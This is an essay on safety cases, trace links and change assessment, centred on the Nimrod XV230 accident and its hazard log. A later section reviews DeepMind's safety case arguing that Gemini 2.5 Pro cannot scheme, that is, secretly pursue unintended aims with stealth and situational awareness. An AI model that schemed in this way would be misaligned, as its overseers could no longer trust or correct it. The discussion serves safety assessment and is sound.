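On this evidence, existing procedures are right to require a full retest of the model, and they should not allow a lighter one because the edit was small. A separate safety argument saves work on requirements and old data, but saves little on verification. Guard tests survive an update best, but the estimate of overall risk does not survive. Agreed plans need a pass mark for each hazard as well as one for the average. Evidence from live use can reveal errors that the tests missed, but it builds up slowly for rare errors because the system seldom meets the conditions that trigger them.

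### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of these studies compared a partial reassessment with a full one. To make that comparison, researchers could start with a simulated factory vehicle that has a guard, a hazard log and a complete safety case. They would then produce several hundred updates of different kinds, such as retraining on more images, correcting labels, adding a category, and retraining with most layers frozen.

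Supporters of each view would form a team. After each update, every team would decide which claims still held, using only the evidence it considers necessary, and record its decisions and the hours they took. A separate group would repeat the whole assurance effort without seeing those decisions, running new tests for every hazard. The researchers could then count how often each team had kept a claim that was no longer true.

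The important updates are those that made at least one claim false, because updates that did no damage would reveal little about what a team could miss. If a team detected the damage in 59 out of 59 damaging updates, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that its method misses the damage in fewer than one in 20. They would need 59 of each kind of update, because a method might work when an update adds images but fail when it adds new categories. A method that passed in the simulator would still need a trial on real vehicles, because nobody has a complete list of what can happen in real aisles.

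## Whether safety cases and trace links work in practice

An engineer can repeat every test that a model update requires and follow every trace link, but the system in service can still be dangerous. Critics of safety cases think this happens too often because linking findings to a safety case improves the documents more than the system. Their best example is a British military aircraft that caught fire in 2006, after its owner had paid for a hazard log, a safety case and an independent adviser.

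### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod designated XV230 refuelled from a tanker over Afghanistan. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes what followed. Within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling, the crew received fire and smoke warnings almost together. Six minutes after the first warning, the pilot of a nearby Harrier saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board. The crew had no chance of putting the fire out because it was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

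Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official inquiry and reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary, Haddon-Cave, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames design flaws that manufacturers introduced at three stages:

- In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, a hot-air pipe that ran through a bay next to a fuel tank.
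- In about 1979, British Aerospace added a second hot duct, which supplied an air-conditioning unit.
- In about 1989, British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air.

Fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in the bay and caught fire on the ducts, which reached about 400 degrees. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so the source of the fuel had to be inferred, and a coroner disagreed about it. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot ducts ignited the fuel.

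The refuelling equipment and the factory's raised lidar both look like harmless changes until someone considers a distant part of the system. An engineer who checked only the new fuel pipes would have missed a duct that had been there for 20 years.

Earlier warnings included fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s and a hot duct that ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004. According to the review chapter reproduced in UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, management had no system for monitoring trends in leaks and no analysis of past duct failures.

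### How hazard H73 stayed in the log

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

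BAE's engineers had recorded the fire hazard from the hot ducts as H73. But they left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and Haddon-Cave found that H73 was both. Because a hazard could be in both groups, the share with at least one of these problems was between 40% and 70%.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team, which had delegated the project to a relatively junior person, later assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated hazard H73 "tolerable". BAE accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures, and apologised, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

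Many of these mistakes were failures to complete or check a link in the chain from hazard to safety case. The table gives an assessment of whether better trace links could have caught each one.

| What went wrong | Could a check of the links have caught it? |
|---|---|
| BAE handed over a log with H73 open and unclassified | Yes. Software can refuse a sign-off while any hazard has that status |
| A hot duct ruptured on XV227 while the safety case was in preparation | Only if someone had linked incident reports about ducts to H73 |
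| The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay | Only if each entry had to name its controls and the evidence that they existed |
| QinetiQ signed without reading the reports | No. The signature would have looked the same in a database |
| The ministry's team rated H73 "tolerable" | No. The entry would then have looked complete |

The last row is the most worrying, because correcting the status of H73 would have tidied the log without making the aircraft any less likely to catch fire. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* tells projects to treat the log as the primary source of the safety case's arguments. A wrong rating in the log can therefore become a false claim in the safety case, even if the two are correctly linked.

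### Setting out to show that a system is safe

Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that people believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They saw the safety case as paperwork.

The flying record supported this belief less than it seemed to. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so when the team finished in 2005, only about 16 years of the record covered it. The RAF had also used the Nimrod much more heavily since the late 1990s, when the aircraft were older and harder to maintain. A safety case should have made someone ask whether the record still applied to the aircraft in its condition at the time.

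*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists twelve shortcomings of military safety cases. For example, authors gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, consultants wrote about aircraft they might never have seen, and auditors checked the process instead of the content. The RAF engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed.

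Similar problems occurred outside the military. When Lord Cullen investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, a former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave also describes seven traps identified by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. In the one most relevant to trace links, a GSN diagram might claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refer the reader to a hazard log where this is less clear. The factory's diagram argues over each hazard in its log, so a reviewer who read only the diagram could be misled in this way. Kelly also warns that colourful, hyperlinked diagrams can make people overconfident, and Haddon-Cave has seen some that were yards long.

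Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will notice the tests it passed and explain away the ones it failed. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, starting early enough to change the design. She also points out how little evidence there is that safety cases work better than other approaches.

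Nimrod supports the first part of this criticism quite well. It is less clear that dropping the safety case would have helped, because the worst error was in the hazard assessment, which Leveson's approach also requires. A team that was sure the aircraft was safe could have rated H73 "tolerable" without writing any argument. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, though nobody can test that.

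### What the ministry changed

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep the safety case, which he calls an invaluable tool, but rename it a "risk case" to remind people that they were managing risk and should not assume safety. He wanted each aircraft type to have one short document, backed by a single risk register, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also agreed with researchers at York that the top claim should be "the risks are controlled", with a list of the areas that still need work, which would have no obvious place under the claim "the system is safe".

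Haddon-Cave also recommended bringing the work in-house. This might have got the crews involved, but it would not have been enough for H73, because the ministry's own team made the final misjudgement. In a later speech, he described the Nimrod safety case as entirely outsourced, but according to his summary, that team did the third phase.

According to Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. It also created a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. In its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the regulator admits that safety cases are "all too often" a store of evidence that isn't connected to the argument. Its audits found that people in military aviation had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a good safety case. The study it commissioned in response reported in October 2016, seven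 years after the review. The manual has a chapter on Nimrod and Kelly's traps, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation includes the same warnings in an appendix for its inspectors.

The problem evidently persisted even after a famous accident and an official list of mistakes. Supporters of safety cases have since proposed more specific remedies, most of which assign someone to challenge the safety case.

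### Independent review

The obvious remedy for confirmation bias is a reviewer who did not write the safety case. QinetiQ was nominally that reviewer on the Nimrod project, but it never clarified its role and sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting.

A reviewer therefore needs time to read the evidence, enough knowledge to question it, and the authority to stop a release. An organisation can test with little effort whether reviewers are reading the evidence. Suppose the factory's safety engineer planted one obvious error in each review package, such as a test report for the wrong model version, and kept a sealed record of it. A reviewer who signed without mentioning the error probably had not read that report. The engineer would have to correct every planted error before release, and reviewers should know in advance that the factory plants them.

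### Recording doubts as defeaters

Engineers can also record doubts in the safety case as defeaters, like those in Adelard's template for change over time. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a requirement that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, with the defeater "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes".

A defeater is a doubt about a safety case's argument, unlike a fault tree, which shows how the system itself might fail. Gohar and colleagues found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often leave out who raised the doubt or why someone dismissed it. When those engineers leave, their successors cannot tell whether the dismissal was sensible.

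The researchers surveyed 46 papers and combined what they found with their own experience of building safety cases. They arrived at 16 things that a record should contain, and arranged them on a card under six questions: what, who, when, where, why and how. An illustrative card for the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt, and how did it arise? | The flying record shows that the aircraft is safe, unless fuel can reach the hot ducts during refuelling. An engineer compared the drawings of the refuelling equipment with those of the ducts |
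| Who raised it? | A maintenance engineer at the Nimrod's home base |
| When? | November 2004, after the duct rupture on XV227; current draft of the safety case |
| Where does it apply? | The bay containing the hot ducts, during refuelling and for some time afterwards |
| Why does it matter? | The record before about 1989 does not cover the permanent refuelling equipment. A fire could destroy the aircraft |
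| How will the project deal with it? | Stop refuelling in the air until engineers separate the fuel from the ducts; review again after any leak. Status: open |

This card would have been much harder to dismiss than a log entry marked "unclassified", because it links the hazard to the exact reason people gave for not worrying about it. But the engineer could have written it only if someone had asked for their view, and it would have had no effect unless someone with authority had read it.

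Cards also take time. If a safety case had 200 doubts and each card took half an hour, the cards alone would take 100 hours. Many would concern trivial matters, which could make the important ones hard to find, as the Nimrod paperwork did. Each card should record severity and likelihood, so that readers can at least sort the cards and start with doubts about hazards that could kill someone.

Gohar and colleagues applied the cards to two systems and left user studies for future work. They show that a card can hold the information a reviewer needs, but nobody has yet measured whether reviewers make better decisions with the cards.

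### Arguing the opposite case

Some AI safety researchers have proposed a stronger remedy, which is to have someone write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous and to review it alongside the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have already reviewed and rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

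The ministry's decision about the name and format of Haddon-Cave's risk case is weak evidence about the AI proposal, which uses "risk case" to mean something different. Haddon-Cave's was a shorter and more sceptical safety case, with one owner and one conclusion. The AI proposal is for a second document, whose author tries to reach the opposite conclusion from the safety case's.

An opposing argument has an advantage over a list of defeaters because it has to show how several weaknesses could combine. For the Nimrod, it would have had to show how the overflowing fuel, the hot duct and the missing fire suppression could together lead to an accident. But opposing arguments are expensive to produce, and a weak one could make a bad safety case look convincing. The factory could reserve them for major changes, such as removing the scanner.

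### Safety cases for frontier AI models

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt safety cases, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues think that much of this work uses the name without the method. In aviation, they argue, an engine is safe to use because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one of many steps. Safety cases for frontier models tend to be written at the end of development, to explain why a finished model has not shown dangerous behaviour in tests. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave found at the ministry.

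Google DeepMind's public safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro has had an unusually thorough outside review. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and it combines two claims:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances.
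- Tests show that the model lacks enough of at least one of them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They read the safety case separately, then checked its logic, listed defeaters, mapped how harm could occur, and developed three arguments for the opposite conclusion.

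The reviewers' most useful result concerns the first claim, which DeepMind supported partly with the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples to this premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error made the trading firm Knight Capital send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. A privileged position and failed controls were enough to cause both events, without any stealth.

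CrowdStrike's loss meets the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm, but Knight Capital's does not. Both were accidents, whereas the safety case is about deliberate sabotage, which overseers might look for in different ways. Still, one accepted change did cause enormous damage under ordinary controls, so the premise needs a better defence.

The reviewers had more trouble with traceability. They wanted the documents that identify hazards, estimate risks and derive safety requirements, but DeepMind did not publish these with the safety case, if they exist. Outsiders therefore cannot trace a test result to a requirement and then to the hazard that requirement is supposed to control. The safety case also does not define "severe harm". Nor does it specify whether "the model" includes its tools, memory and safeguards, so readers cannot tell which of these were part of the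 system tested.

According to the model card, if a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, DeepMind assumes that models developed before its next regular tests will also lack that capability. The reviewers point out that the argument relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are actively trying to improve because they make a model more useful. The reviewers want the safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

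This review supports both sides of the dispute. The reviewers could criticize the premise about human oversight only because DeepMind had written it down and published it, and they praise the safety case for being more explicit than most public justifications. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy the model or had written it only as research. If it played no part in the decision, it may have improved public understanding without making the model any safer.

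The review also took about four person-months to cover one argument about one type of risk, so nobody could repeat it in full for a model that changes every month. Two reviewers weighed the test evidence with a formal theory of confirmation, and reported that the exercise made them think carefully but that its results were not directly useful.

### Field studies of trace links

The evidence about trace links is better than the evidence about safety cases as a whole, although most of it comes from conventional software. In *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability When Evolving and Maintaining a Software System?* (2015), Mäder and Egyed gave 71 people maintenance tasks from two real projects, with trace links for half the tasks. With links, participants worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

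This is a large effect from a controlled experiment, so it is good evidence that links help people find what a change affects. But the researchers supplied the links, so participants did not have to create or maintain them. The links also connected requirements to code. Links for the factory's navigation model have to run through data and tests instead, and may help less.

Trace links in industry are probably worse than those in the experiment. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) collected 97 responses from 28 countries and 16 industries. Respondents most often worked out the effects of a change on safety evidence entirely by hand, and their most frequent complaint was insufficient tool support. Ordinary practice could be even worse, because people who answer such a survey are probably more interested in the subject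 than their colleagues. The systematic review *Safety Case Maintenance* also found that revision by hand was normal, which suggests that practice had not changed much by the time the review was published.

Better tools help somewhat. *Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System* (Borg, Wnuk and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool built for a company that makes industrial control systems. When an engineer receives a fault report, the tool searches earlier reports and suggests which documents a repair might affect. The researchers ran it on 12 years of the company's reports, then gave it to two development teams on different continents. About 40% of the items that a change affected appeared among the tool's first ten suggestions.

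If a change to the factory vehicle affected ten documents, an engineer could expect to find four of them in that list. The list would be useful as a reminder, but it would be dangerous to rely on it instead of thinking through the effects of the change. Developers said in interviews that they valued the tool, but this does not show that they missed fewer effects. Like a tag search, the tool also misses connections that nobody recorded, and the 40% figure does not account for them.

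These studies support the claim that correct links make impact analysis faster and more complete. None of them measured accidents or whether managers approved dangerous changes. The Nimrod project failed at the step from a more complete analysis to a better decision, and the evidence on that step consists mainly of accident inquiries and expert opinion. Inquiries are a biased sample because they follow accidents, so they leave out aircraft that did not crash after a safety case uncovered a fault.

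### Data that would settle the dispute

Accident statistics would be the most direct evidence, but serious accidents are too rare. Suppose that vehicles without a safety case cause one death per 100,000 vehicle-years, and that a safety case halves that rate. Researchers would need about 4.7 million vehicle-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 40 vehicles per factory, each group would need about 118,000 factories for a year. Companies that adopt safety cases also tend to change their training, equipment and management at the same time, so even a clear fall in accidents would be hard to attribute to the safety cases.

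Records of decisions would be much easier to collect. For each release, an organisation could record:

- what the project redesigned, restricted or cancelled because of the safety case;
- how many hazards were open or unclassified at sign-off;
- how many ratings someone reduced without new evidence;
- how long it took to reopen a claim after a relevant incident.

If a company's safety cases have not changed any decision in five years, it has reason to suspect that they are only paperwork. Two years before the accident, the Nimrod project would have scored poorly on at least the second measure.

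Records cannot show what would have happened without a safety case, so researchers would also need an experiment. They could assemble realistic evidence packages for a factory vehicle and plant a serious error in half of them. Experienced engineers would decide whether to approve, restrict or refuse each vehicle. One group would get only the test reports and hazard log. A second would also get a safety case and trace links, and a third would get all of this plus a set of defeaters. Every group would have the same amount of time, because otherwise extra time might explain any improvement.

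If reviewers catch half the errors without a safety case and 70% with one, about 93 flawed packages per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should also count how often each group rejects a sound vehicle, since a reviewer who rejects every vehicle would catch every error.

The planted errors should include both broken links, such as an outdated test report or a hazard still marked "open", and wrong judgements in a complete record, such as the "tolerable" rating for H73. If safety cases helped reviewers find only the broken links, the critics would be largely right, and companies would do better to spend the money on people who can challenge the ratings.
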